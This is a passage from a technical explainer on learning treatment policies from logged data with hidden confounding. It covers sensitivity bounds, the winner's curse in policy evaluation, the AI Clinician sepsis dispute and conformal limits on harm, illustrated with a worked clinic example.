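The most direct remedy is to start recording severity, but the record has to be accurate. Suppose the clinic uses fever as a stand-in for severity and compares patients with the same fever status. Fever matches severity in 80% of patients, yet the clinic still treats no one, because it estimates 0.57 for treating everyone and 0.72 for treating nobody. It got the right answer from the same fever data when it combined them with referral letters. Even with a severity score that was right for 96% of patients, the clinic would leave apparently mild cases untreated, but it would treat everyone if the score were right for 97%.

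More accurate measurement costs money that could pay for a larger sample. *Better Measurement or Larger Samples?* (Opocher, 2026) studies this choice with data from a trial of cash transfers to small entrepreneurs in rural India. Five other entrepreneurs had ranked each participant's business skill. According to the paper's introduction, using the rankings to choose recipients raised average welfare by 3% and cut the probability of a welfare loss by a third. The abstract instead gives a 5% increase in welfare and a 50% cut in the probability of a loss. With a limited budget, it was better to collect two rankings per person and spend the rest on more participants.

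Because the trial assigned transfers at random, these figures measure the value of better targeting, not of removing bias. In Opocher's theory, adding a hidden trait to the rule helps only if the differences in effect it explains outweigh the measurement error and the added complexity of the policy class. With a confounded log, measuring hidden traits should become more valuable relative to adding participants, since adding participants doesn't reduce the bias.

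## Learning when hidden confounding is bounded

A clinic with no instrument, no proxies and no trial can still work out how badly each policy might do if it assumes a limit on how strongly the missing variable influenced its doctors. Statisticians call this *sensitivity analysis*. In 1959, Cornfield and colleagues used an early form of it to ask whether a hidden cause could explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. A learner can use it to choose the policy with the best worst case. This resembles the pessimistic methods for sampling error, except that the uncertainty from confounding does not shrink as the log grows.

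### The marginal sensitivity model

The usual way to state the limit is the *marginal sensitivity model*, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006. It uses odds, where a probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). As before, e is the nominal propensity of an action, which ignores the hidden variable, and π₀ is the true one. The model assumes that for everyone

1/Γ ≤ [ π₀ / (1 − π₀) ] / [ e / (1 − e) ] ≤ Γ

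With Γ = 1 there is no hidden confounding. With Γ = 2, a patient whose chance of treatment was 1/2 according to the record could have had a true chance anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3.

In the clinic without a severity column, the nominal propensity is 0.5 for everyone, so the nominal odds are 1. The true odds of treatment are 9 for severe patients and 1/9 for mild ones, so the model holds for any Γ of at least 9. The model restricts only the link between the hidden variable and the action; the hidden variable may affect recovery by any amount.

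Rearranging the inequality gives a range for the inverse of the true propensity, which is the weight that IPS should have used:

1 + (1/e − 1)/Γ ≤ 1/π₀ ≤ 1 + Γ(1/e − 1)

For Γ = 9, the range is 1.11 to 10, with treated severe patients at the bottom and treated mild patients at the top.

### Improving on a baseline

Kallus and Zhou built a learning method on this model in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) and published an extended version in 2021. One of their motivating cases is hormone replacement therapy. In the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, women who took the hormones had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. In the parallel randomised trial, heart disease rose so much among treated women that investigators stopped treatment early. One suspected confounder is a healthy lifestyle, which the records did not capture.

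Their method compares each candidate with a baseline policy π_b, such as current guidelines or treating nobody. It looks for the candidate whose improvement over the baseline is largest under the least favourable weights. (They and Hess and colleagues use losses; everything here is in rewards except the test scores.) The estimated improvement is

Σₐ [ Σ Wᵢ (π(a | xᵢ) − π_b(a | xᵢ)) rᵢ / Σ Wᵢ ]

where both inner sums run over the rows with action a, and each Wᵢ may lie anywhere in its allowed range. The algorithm repeats three steps.

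1. For each action, sort the rows by (π − π_b) r, their contribution to the improvement.
2. Give the largest allowed weight to rows below some cut-off and the smallest to rows above it, and search for the cut-off that makes the improvement lowest.
3. Hold those weights fixed and adjust the policy to raise the improvement.

The baseline's improvement over itself is zero whatever the weights, so the learner returns the baseline if it finds no candidate with a worst-case improvement above zero. Kallus and Zhou prove that, with high probability, the learned policy's true improvement is at least the worst-case estimate minus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. The guarantee requires a large enough Γ, true propensities that all exceed some positive constant, and a policy class of limited complexity. The clinic could therefore adopt a new policy safely without learning the size of the treatment effect.

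To test the method on the hormone study, they learned policies from the records of 48,458 women and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was blood pressure minus an invented bonus for treatment, which stood in for the relief of menopausal symptoms. With a moderate bonus, policies learned without accounting for hidden confounding did worse than treating nobody, while the robust policy did better at some values of Γ. With a small bonus, the robust policy avoided harm but could not improve on treating nobody. With a large bonus, it did worse than plain IPS because it kept returning to the baseline. Because the researchers chose the bonus, these results show how the method behaves but cannot be used to decide who should take hormones.

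### A bound without an inner search

The method's worst case can be worse than any outcome consistent with the log. In the clinic with Γ = 9, it gives a weight of 1.11 to each treated patient who recovered and 10 to each treated patient who did not. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives a recovery rate under "treat everyone" of 0.54 × 1.11/(0.54 × 1.11 + 0.46 × 10), or about 0.12. But 270 of the 1,000 logged patients were treated and recovered, so the rate cannot be below 0.27. When the weights are rescaled to the size of the whole clinic, each treated patient who recovered has a weight of 0.43, which implies a probability of treatment above 1.

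This settles, at least for the clinic, a disagreement about whether Kallus and Zhou's bound on improvement is *sharp*, meaning that no tighter bound is valid. Hess and colleagues describe it as sharp, but Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, call it loose. Edmonds, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders*, also found that the set of weights allows distributions that contradict the observed data.

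The missing condition is that the weights of the treated patients must average 2, because half of the patients have to stand for all of them. If some treated patients have a weight of 10 and the rest 1.11, only one in ten can have the larger weight. In general the share is 1/(1 + Γ), and the worst case gives the large weight to the people with the lowest rewards. This leads to a formula for the lowest possible average reward of action a in context x:

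Q_low(a, x) = e Q + (1 − e) [ Q/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ) L ]

Here Q is the average recorded reward of the people in that context who got the action, and L is the average over the lowest 1/(1 + Γ) share of those rewards. The first term covers people who got the action. The second covers everyone else, whose average reward under that action might have been closer to the worst recorded outcomes. Replacing L with the average of the highest rewards gives the upper limit Q_high. The worst-case value of a policy is then

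V_low(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | X) Q_low(a, X) ]

Hess and colleagues took the formula for a single action from earlier work on sensitivity analysis and proved that the resulting bound on a policy's value is sharp. The bound needs no inner search because the worst case for each action in each context does not depend on the policy, so the learner can calculate it once. In Kallus and Zhou's method, the cut-off depends on the policy and applies across all contexts, so a few badly estimated propensities can move it and change the weights of many other rows.

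The formula requires estimates of the nominal propensity, the cutoff for the lowest share of rewards, and the average rewards above and below that cutoff. Errors in these estimates would carry directly into the bound, so Hess and colleagues add an importance-weighted correction, as in a doubly robust estimator. The corrected estimator is *efficient*, meaning it has the smallest variance achievable in large samples. In their simulations, it produced better policies than the uncorrected formula. Jin, Xu and colleagues derive a similar estimator and prove that its components may be learned at the same slow rates as in Athey and Wager's work. Their version also turns each row into a set of scores, so existing decision-tree software can find the policy.

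### The clinic at Γ = 9

For treated patients, the lowest tenth of outcomes are all failures, so L = 0 and Q_low = 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.54/9 = 0.30. The table gives the range of possible values for both policies.

| Assumed limit | Treat everyone (true value 0.70) | Treat nobody (true value 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| Γ = 1 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Γ = 2 | 0.41 to 0.66 | 0.63 to 0.81 |
| Γ = 9 | 0.30 to 0.74 | 0.42 to 0.86 |
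| No limit | 0.27 to 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.88 |

With Γ = 2, both ranges miss the true value, so assuming too little confounding still gives misleading results. With Γ = 9, both ranges include it, but they overlap too much to tell which policy is better and are nearly as wide as they would be with no assumption.

A learner that maximises the worst-case value compares the lower limits, 0.30 and 0.42, and treats nobody, which is the inferior policy. It would make the same choice at every Γ, because the lower limit for "treat nobody" is always higher. Hess and colleagues write that, with enough data, optimising their bound also optimises the true value. The clinic is a counterexample, because the regret is still 0.15 with a correct Γ and unlimited data. The guarantee that at least 42% of patients will recover is still correct.

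### Experiments

Hess and colleagues simulated data with two actions, one recorded variable and one hidden coin toss that affected both the action and the reward. All methods trained neural-network policies, and the two robust methods received the true Γ. The table gives each method's average regret against a random policy over ten runs. Lower regret is better, and negative regret means the policy beat random choice.

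| Method | Γ = 2 | Γ = 4 | Γ = 6 | Γ = 10 | Γ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | −1.31 | −0.60 | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Doubly robust | −1.30 | −0.71 | −0.18 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Kallus and Zhou | −1.21 | −0.70 | −0.40 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| Hess and colleagues | −1.12 | −1.00 | −0.89 | −0.64 | −0.30 |

With weak confounding, plain IPS performed best and the new method worst, so protecting against confounding hurts performance when there is little of it. From Γ = 4 onwards, the new method led by a wide margin. It was also insensitive to the choice of Γ. When the true value was 7, the new method still beat the doubly robust learner even with its own Γ set to 100, whereas Kallus and Zhou's method soon returned to its baseline as Γ was raised.

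Part of this difference arises because the methods have different objectives. A learner that maximises worst-case value has no baseline to return to, so it keeps choosing between actions however large Γ becomes. The comparison therefore does not isolate the benefit of the tighter bound.

Caution does not fully explain the older method's results either. In a test based on a trial of home visits for infants, Kallus and Zhou's method had a regret of −0.02 even with Γ set to 1, compared with −0.32 for IPS and −2.42 for the new method. With Γ = 1 there is no worst case to search for, so the cause was more likely noisy weights or poor optimisation.

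Hess and colleagues ran a test on real outcomes from the International Stroke Trial, which randomly gave patients aspirin, heparin, both or neither. The reward was the number of days until death. To create a hidden confounder, they deleted the records of 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then removed the blood pressure column. Because the trial was randomised, they could still estimate how well each policy would have done.

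Their method found the best policy of all those tested. It did best at Γ = 24 and was worse than its rivals only at very small values of Γ. But if the treatment groups were equally large and half of the patients had above-average blood pressure, the deletions would correspond to a Γ of only about 2. The test is good evidence that the method can help with real outcomes, but the best-performing Γ is a poor indicator of how much confounding was present.

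### Three meanings of "robust"

Jin, Xu and colleagues compare three goals a cautious learner might have. The lowest possible benefit of treatment in a context, τ_low, is Q_low for treatment minus Q_high for no treatment. The highest, τ_high, is Q_high for treatment minus Q_low for no treatment. In the clinic these are 0.30 − 0.86 = −0.56 and 0.74 − 0.42 = 0.33.

*Worst-case value* compares the lower limits of the two actions and takes the higher one. *Worst-case improvement* changes the baseline decision only if the whole range from τ_low to τ_high favours the change. *Minimax regret* makes the largest possible shortfall from the best policy as small as possible. If the range includes zero and the policy class is unrestricted, this means treating at random with probability

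τ_high / (τ_high − τ_low)

For the clinic this is 0.33/0.89, or 37%. The largest possible regret is then 0.21, compared with 0.33 for treating nobody and 0.56 for treating everyone.

They also consider a fourth option, letting people go on choosing as they did when the log was made. Its value is the average logged reward, so estimating it requires no assumption about confounding. In the clinic, this option means leaving the decision to the doctors, and 64.5% of their patients recover.

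| Goal at Γ = 9 | Decision | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value | Treat nobody | 0.55 |
| Improvement over treating nobody | Treat nobody | 0.55 |
| Improvement over treating everyone | Treat everyone | 0.70 |
| Minimax regret | Treat 37% at random | 0.61 |
| Worst-case value, with the doctors' choices as an option | Leave it to the doctors | 0.645 |

The same log and Γ lead to four different decisions. "Treat everyone" does best here, but only because the baseline happened to be right. The last row has a better justification, since the doctors can see severity, which is unavailable to any policy based on the log.

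Hess and colleagues call the first two goals equivalent, but the table is a counterexample. The goals are equivalent under their own bound on improvement, which subtracts the baseline's best case from the candidate's worst case, because the baseline's best case is the same for every candidate. But this bound is loose. When "treat everyone" is both the candidate and the baseline, the bound allows the candidate to be 0.44 worse, because it uses a recovery rate of 0.30 for the candidate and 0.74 for the baseline. The sharp bound counts only the contexts in which the two policies differ.

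In a simulation with 2,000 rows and a true Γ of about 4.5, Jin, Xu and colleagues compared the goals under different assumed values of Γ. A learner that ignored confounding treated 95% of people. As the assumed Γ rose, Kallus and Zhou's method cut treatment abruptly, while a learner with the sharp bound on improvement cut it gradually. This comparison is a cleaner test of the bound than the one by Hess and colleagues, because both methods seek improvement over a baseline. The improvement goal gave higher true rewards than the worst-case value goal when the assumed Γ was too small, and lower rewards when it was too large. The improvement goal did best at an assumed Γ of about 2.7, so setting Γ to its true value does not necessarily give the highest average reward.

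### Justifying a value of Γ

An analyst cannot estimate Γ from the log, because the log does not contain the true propensities. In one common approach, the analyst leaves out one recorded variable at a time, re-estimates the propensities and measures how much the odds change. A specialist then uses these changes as a benchmark to judge whether any unrecorded variable could change the odds as much.

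The result depends on which variables are included in the comparison. In the hormone study, leaving out any variable except the strongest predictors, such as age, changed the odds by a factor of roughly 0.8 to 1.2. Kallus and Zhou therefore treat 1.2 as a plausible limit if no hidden variable is as informative as age. Jin, Xu and colleagues studied 3,826 children, some of whom had attended Head Start, an American preschool programme for poor families. They included the strongest variable, family income, in the comparison, which gave a Γ of 3.6. Without it, the next strongest would have given about 2.6.

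The benchmark can also be far too low. Suppose the clinic records fever but not severity, with fever in 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, as in the earlier example. The chance of treatment is then 74% with a fever and 26% without, so leaving out fever changes the odds by a factor of 2.8. But a mild patient with a fever has nominal odds of 2.8 and true odds of 1/9, so the model holds only if Γ is at least 25.6. Recording fever raises this minimum from 9, because Γ has to cover the patient whose nominal and true odds differ most.

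Another approach is to find the smallest Γ at which the conclusion is no longer certain. In the original clinic, treatment appears to lower the recovery rate by 0.21. The range for the benefit first includes zero at Γ = 1.84, which in this case is the ratio of the two failure rates, 0.46 and 0.25. The clinic can then ask whether its doctors might have known something that nearly doubled or halved the odds of treatment. This is surely possible, since doctors routinely judge how ill their patients are. The calculation does not identify the best policy, but it gives the clinic a good reason not to stop treating people.

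An instrument in the log can also provide a reference point for Γ. Jin, Xu and colleagues used a job training study in which eligibility was random but about 23% of people did not follow their assignment. They chose the smallest Γ that made their lower limits at least as cautious as those from the instrument for 80% of participants. Even within this one dataset, the chosen Γ depended on the objective: it was 2.5 for the improvement goal and 4.5 for the worst-case value.

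Kallus and Zhou suggest plotting the consequences of choosing the wrong Γ. They train a policy for each of several values of Γ, then calculate each policy's worst-case improvement under all the other values. In the hormone study, a policy trained with Γ = 1.14 appeared safe for Γ up to about 1.2, and lost little of its improvement if confounding was weaker. A policy trained with Γ = 1.05 could do harm if Γ was 1.1. Jin, Xu and colleagues still describe the choice of Γ as unresolved.

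### The charge of over-caution

The job-training study provides the strongest evidence for this charge. With Γ = 1, the policies learned under both goals recommend training almost everyone. With Γ = 1.5, the policy for the improvement goal recommends training almost nobody, and from Γ = 2.5 the policy for the worst-case value recommends it for only about 5%. Both calibrated values of Γ fall in the range where the method recommends training for very few people. The rule that Jin, Xu and colleagues highlight, which trains people with at least 10.5 years of education and earlier earnings below $35,144, comes from Γ = 2. By contrast, a minimax-regret policy based on the instrument would train about 96% of participants.

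The Head Start results were less extreme. The policy that ignored confounding sent no children to Head Start, while the robust one sent 7.6%, all from poorer families whose mothers had low test scores. Jin, Xu and colleagues note that this fits the programme's purpose. That agreement is a reasonable check on plausibility, but nobody knows whether those children would have learned more in Head Start.

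Defenders of these methods can argue that much of the caution is avoidable. The sharp bound removes impossible cases. Kallus and Zhou also offer a version that limits the average change in the weights as well as the change for each person, which suits a hospital where doctors mostly followed the recorded information, with a few exceptions. Edmonds and colleagues, who predict risk instead of choosing policies, add the assumption that past decision-makers used their extra information to make better decisions on average. Their method reduced errors in the predicted probabilities by up to 9.8% compared with the best existing method.

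Except for the sharp bound, each of these options replaces caution with another assumption that can't be confirmed from the log. The clinic would do better to choose a sensible fallback for when the evidence is unclear. Treating nobody in those cases could deprive patients of a treatment that works, but leaving the decision to the doctors would make patients no worse off than they are now. When Jin, Xu and colleagues added this option to the job-training study, the learner left 98.5% of applicants to choose for themselves at Γ = 1.5.

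### Policy classes that fit every row

These guarantees again assume a policy class of limited complexity. Kallus and Zhou require a finite version of the VC dimension, and Jin, Xu and colleagues require one that grows more slowly than √n. Hess and colleagues use the *Rademacher complexity* R, which measures how well the policies in a class can match a series of random coin tosses. If no reward is larger than B in absolute size, then with probability at least 1 − δ every policy in the class satisfies

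V(π) ≥ V̂_low(π) − 2C ( R + 2.5 √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ) ), with C = 2B (1 + 1/Γ + Γ)

where V̂_low is the estimate of the worst-case value. In the clinic with Γ = 9, the factor 2C is about 40. Even if R were zero, the clinic would need about 1.9 million rows to bring the margin below 0.1 with δ = 0.05. For a class that can choose the action separately in every row, R stays at about 0.5, so the margin is always more than 20 and the guarantee is empty.

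The estimator's correction also gives every row its own noisy score, which an interpolating class can fit just as it fit the cross-fitted doubly robust scores. Because C grows with Γ, the two problems compound. When Γ is large, doubling it roughly doubles the margin, so the clinic would need about four times as many rows for the same guarantee with the same policy class.

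## Checking a learned policy before it is used

An organisation that has learned a policy from its log still needs to know how well the policy will do in practice. The guarantees in earlier sections are often too loose for this, so most organisations rely on an estimate of the policy's value. They should not use the estimate they used to pick the policy, because it is too high on average even when every propensity is correct.

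### The winner's curse

The *winner's curse* is the upward bias in the estimated value of whichever option looks best. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value the most.

Suppose the clinic has a log of 1,000 rows and chooses between "treat everyone" (value 0.70) and "treat severe only" (value 0.65) by comparing their IPS estimates. It picks the worse policy in roughly a quarter of such logs, so the policy it picks has an average value of 0.688. The higher estimate averages 0.710, so the clinic expects, on average, about two more recoveries per hundred patients than it will get, even though each estimate is unbiased on its own.

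The bias always has this direction when a learner maximises an unbiased estimate. On every log, the winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for π_Π, the best policy in the class. Averaging over logs gives

E[ V̂(π̂) ] ≥ V(π_Π) ≥ E[ V(π̂) ]

The average overestimate is therefore at least as large as the average regret. It grows with the number of candidates and the noise in their estimates, as in the earlier example with a hundred noisy rules.

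*Sample splitting* removes this bias. The clinic learns the policy on one part of the log and estimates its value on the rest. With correct propensities and overlap, this estimate is unbiased however rich the policy class is, because the clinic fixed the policy before looking at those rows. If a neural network has copied every logged action, its estimated value on the held-out rows will fall, on average, to its true value for new patients.

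Tuning can bring the bias back. Suppose the clinic trains ten policies with different penalty strengths, all with a true value of 0.65, and scores them on held-out rows with a standard error of 0.065. If the errors are independent, the best score averages 0.75. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, which is more realistic for policies learned from the same data, the best score still averages 0.72. The clinic can use these scores to choose a penalty, but it needs a third set of rows to estimate the value of the chosen policy. If it changes the policy after seeing that estimate, those rows become tuning data too.

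### Choosing a policy that a test can confirm

A held-out estimate may be too noisy to show that the new policy is better than the old one. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) therefore choose a policy by considering both its expected improvement over the logging policy and its expected *z-score*, which is the improvement divided by the standard error of the held-out IPS estimate. The usual threshold for statistical significance is a z-score of 1.96.

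The clinic example shows how far the two aims can conflict. The table compares each policy with the doctors' current practice, assuming 1,000 held-out rows.

| Policy | Improvement | Standard error | Expected z-score | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.055 | 0.063 | 0.9 | 14% |
| Treat all severe patients, keep present habits for mild ones | 0.010 | 0.004 | 2.4 | 66% |

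If the new policy treats mild patients as the clinic does now, each of them has a weight of 1. Their outcomes then cancel out of the comparison with the logging policy and add no noise to it. The clinic can probably confirm a small improvement but not the large one.

The method has three steps.

1. Fit a model on the training rows that predicts the mean and variance of the outcome under each action.
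2. Use these predictions to find the policies for which no alternative offers both a larger expected improvement and a higher expected z-score.
3. Choose one of these policies and evaluate it with IPS on the held-out rows.

The number ζ determines the choice in step 3 by limiting how much variance the policy may add per unit of expected improvement. To aim for an improvement of λ and a z-score of at least Z, an analyst sets ζ below 2λ/Z². The policy with the highest z-score stays close to the logging policy. It makes better actions somewhat more likely for everyone whose treatment it could improve, and the shift stops when the probability of some action reaches zero for some person. POEM also penalises variance, but the strength of its penalty is not linked to a significance test in this way.

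Bastani and colleagues tested the new method on a randomised trial of 22 text messages encouraging 680,000 pharmacy customers in the United States to get a flu vaccine. They trained on about 475,000 people and held back about 203,000. A reward model predicted that sending each person the best message for them would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. On the held-out data, the estimated gain from doing this was 3.5% and not statistically significant. A policy from the new method also had an estimated gain of 3.5%, but it was significant at the 95% level. A more cautious policy had half the estimated gain and was significant at the 99% level.

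The method therefore made the gain easier to confirm without making it larger. Even that result may be slightly optimistic, because the paper picks out these two policies by their scores on the held-out rows. A simulation of refugee resettlement provides a useful control, since none of the method's policies showed a significant improvement when no policy could improve on the existing assignments.

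### Evaluation with a reward model

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), by the same three researchers, shows that sample splitting is not enough if the evaluation relies on a reward model. They found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that learned a policy from data and reported its estimated benefit. Of these, 53 used a model to predict the outcomes of actions nobody took, and 35 used exactly the same model both to choose the policy and to evaluate it.

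Training a second model on separate rows does not help if both models make the same mistake. In an example from the paper, doses range from 0 to 1 and the historical doses are random. The benefit rises steadily to 1 at a dose of, say, 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. A straight line through the origin fits this very well, with a typical error of 0.06. It predicts a benefit of 0.995 at the maximum dose, so the learner chooses that dose, where the true benefit is 0. With unlimited data, fitting to any half of the log gives the same line, so a second model would repeat the error. The paper proves that penalties on large coefficients can have a similar effect even when the model has the correct form.

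The larger test simulated refugee resettlement in the United States, with 43 locations and random historical assignments. The chance of finding work depended on the person and on the place, but not on the combination of the two, so when every location was full, moving people around could not change the expected number in work. Model-based evaluation still estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of real programmes that used this kind of evaluation had reported gains of 22–75%. The simulation does not prove that the published gains were false, and one of the research groups has since developed estimates that don't rely on a model.

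An organisation can still learn its policy from a reward model, as long as it evaluates the policy by weighting held-out rows. It can also use the doubly robust estimator for the evaluation if the propensities are known. With 43 possible actions, however, the weights are large and the estimate may be too noisy to be useful.

*Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* describes fine-tuning language models as the same one-step problem. The prompt is the context, the generated text is the action, and the reward usually comes from a model that approximates human feedback. A developer who measured the improvement with that reward model would risk the same bias. But unlike a resettlement agency, which can't place the same family twice, the developer can also generate new answers and ask people to rate them.

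### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute over this kind of evaluation concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the best doses are uncertain. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) learned a dosing policy from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital.

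The system, called the AI Clinician, sorts patients into 750 states using 48 variables. It recommends one of 25 combinations of doses every four hours. The reward is 100 for survival and −100 for death. The researchers trained 500 versions on different random samples of the records and chose the one with the highest 95% lower bound on its value, estimated from held-out patients. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. Its estimated value there was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors.

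Choosing the highest of 500 lower bounds is also subject to the winner's curse. If each bound is correct 95% of the time, about 25 will be too high on average, and the highest is likely to be one of these. Testing the policy on other units avoided reusing the same patients. But an estimate of 84.5 implies a death rate of at most about 8%, whereas 16.4% of these patients had died in hospital. A policy that halved deaths from sepsis would be extraordinary, so the estimate needs scrutiny.

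Because treatment is a sequence of decisions, the importance weight of a patient's whole stay is a product with one factor per decision:

w = Πₜ π(aₜ | xₜ) / π₀(aₜ | xₜ)

Suppose a policy always recommends one action and doctors choose it half the time. Over 13 decisions, only one stay in 8,192 matches the policy throughout. That stay has a weight of 8,192, and the rest have a weight of zero. Komorowski and colleagues avoided zero weights by evaluating a version of their policy that follows the recommendation 99% of the time. The other 24 actions share the remaining 1%, so a single disagreement typically reduces a stay's weight by a factor of more than 2,000.

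Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, had already measured this problem on similar records from the same hospital. Their co-authors included several developers of the AI Clinician. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight under the policy that the team learned. These patients stayed for 3.7 four-hour intervals on average, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

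One of the estimators ranked "never treat" above every other policy, including the doctors' own. The only patients who matched that policy were those who never received either treatment. They were less ill to begin with, so the estimator was in effect comparing mild cases with all patients.

The 2018 paper also reported that patients whose actual doses were closest to the AI Clinician's recommendations were the least likely to die. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own learned policy, for a policy that recommended random doses and for one that recommended no treatment. Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, so patients whose doses are far above a low recommendation tend to die more often, whether or not the recommendation is good.

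Jeter and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a policy of giving no drugs usually outperformed the doctors in the AI Clinician's evaluation too. In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the developers agreed that the no-drug estimate is based on the healthiest patients, but argued that this bias did not affect their system, which recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. They added that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment.

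The reply shows that the system did not simply learn to withhold drugs. The estimated value is still unreliable, because an estimator that rates no treatment above ordinary care cannot be trusted to rank a third policy correctly. A match rate of 5% at each decision also leaves almost no patients who match for a whole stay. The developers wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

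Later work has not settled whether the policy would save lives. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, instead assessed the AI Clinician against four defined clinical hazards. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, a later study of sepsis treatment, repeats the warning that withholding treatment from critical patients can get a very high estimated value. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) recommends treating most such policies as sources of hypotheses. It notes that hidden confounding is likely because doctors act on impressions that never enter the record, and it calls for prospective studies before anyone uses these systems to guide treatment.

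### From the log to live use

Online systems are easier to test, but estimates from their logs can also mislead. For example, the Criteo banner policy's live results did not match its held-out estimate. If Gilotte and colleagues are right that each banner affects how users respond to later ones, more held-out rows would not have revealed the problem, because the users in those rows had seen the old policy's sequences of banners.

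People click less on search results further down the page, and an analyst can correct for this with a model of how people click. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* develops a method that uses this correction and guarantees, with high probability, that a new ranking is no worse than the one already in use. The guarantee fails if the model doesn't match how users behave, so the thesis adds a second method whose guarantee does not depend on user behaviour.

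*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) sets out a sequence of checks for medical systems. After making retrospective estimates, analysts stress-test them by varying the definition of the outcome, the mix of patients and the assumed amount of hidden confounding. The next step is *silent deployment*, in which the system makes recommendations for current patients but nobody acts on them. Doctors then see the recommendations in a limited setting, and finally a controlled trial measures whether patients do better. Monitoring continues after launch, because patients and medical practice change.

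The table shows which failures each kind of check can detect.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| IPS estimate on untouched rows | Overfitting, the winner's curse | Hidden confounders if the propensities are estimates; effects of one decision on the next |
| Average weight and effective sample size | Poor overlap, propensity overfitting | Confounding; errors that cancel between contexts |
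| Retraining on redrawn actions | Policies that copy the log | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Sensitivity analysis | Conclusions that a given amount of confounding could reverse | How much confounding there is |
| Silent deployment | Faulty data, implausible recommendations | Effects on outcomes |
| Randomised rollout | Benefit or harm from the system in actual use | Rare harms, later changes |

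Brandfonbrener and colleagues exposed unstable objectives by retraining on redrawn actions. This check needs a simulator, because a real log doesn't record what would have followed a different action. An easier version changes only the algorithm's random starting point. When Gottesman and colleagues did this for the step that groups patients into states, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices, which would give a hospital reason to distrust any one of them.

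Randomised rollout is the only check in the table that measures the effect on outcomes without assuming unconfoundedness. It can also need fewer patients than an evaluation on logged data. The clinic would need about 1,140 patients in each arm of a trial to have an 80% chance of confirming that "treat everyone" beats the doctors, compared with about 10,400 held-out rows of its log. The trial would also include the doctors' reactions to the system. Zhao notes that clinicians may accept, delay or ignore a recommendation, so the policy patients receive depends on both the software and the staff.

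### Limiting the number of people harmed

A policy can raise the average outcome and still harm many people. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, give the example of a treatment that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. Their method limits the *harm rate*, which is the probability that a new person gets the treatment and does worse than they would have done without it:

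P( π̂(X) = 1 and R(1) < R(0) ) ≤ α

The organisation chooses α. If α is 0.05, the policy will harm at most 50 people in every 1,000 on average.

No row of a log can confirm that treatment harmed someone, because harm depends on both potential rewards and the row records only one. Some rows do rule harm out. A treated patient who recovered was not harmed, and an untreated patient who did not recover could not have been made worse by treatment. The method uses observable substitutes for harm and treats each decision as a hypothesis test.

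1. A model scores how likely treatment is to harm each person.
2. The method compares the new person's score with the scores of people in the log, using whichever of their records say most about possible harm.
3. The comparison gives a p-value for the hypothesis that treatment would harm this person, and the policy treats them only if the p-value is at most α.

This is a form of *conformal inference*, whose guarantees depend on new cases coming from the same population as the old ones. The guarantee holds even if the scoring model is wrong, although a poor model leads the policy to treat fewer of the people it could safely help. In a randomised experiment with known propensities, the limit holds exactly for a log of any size. With observational data it holds only approximately, and any excess over the limit shrinks as the log grows if either the propensity model or the outcome model is consistent.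 Unlike the regret bounds in earlier sections, these results do not get weaker as the policy class gets richer.

The guarantee requires the treatment and outcome to be binary. It also requires unconfoundedness, so it does not protect a clinic that never recorded severity. Because the limit is a share of everyone who arrives, a policy with α = 0.05 that treats only a tenth of people could harm half of those it treats.

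Caution can also lead to a worse policy. Among the clinic's severe patients, 30% would recover without treatment and 50% would not recover with it. The log is consistent with everyone in the first group also being in the second, so treatment might harm as many as 30% of severe patients. For mild patients, the highest possible figure is 10%. With α = 0.05, the best policy that is certain to stay within the limit treats all the mild patients and none of the severe ones. Its value is 0.60, below the 0.645 the doctors already achieve. The clinic could treat everyone only if it raised α to 0.20, even though the treatment may harm nobody.
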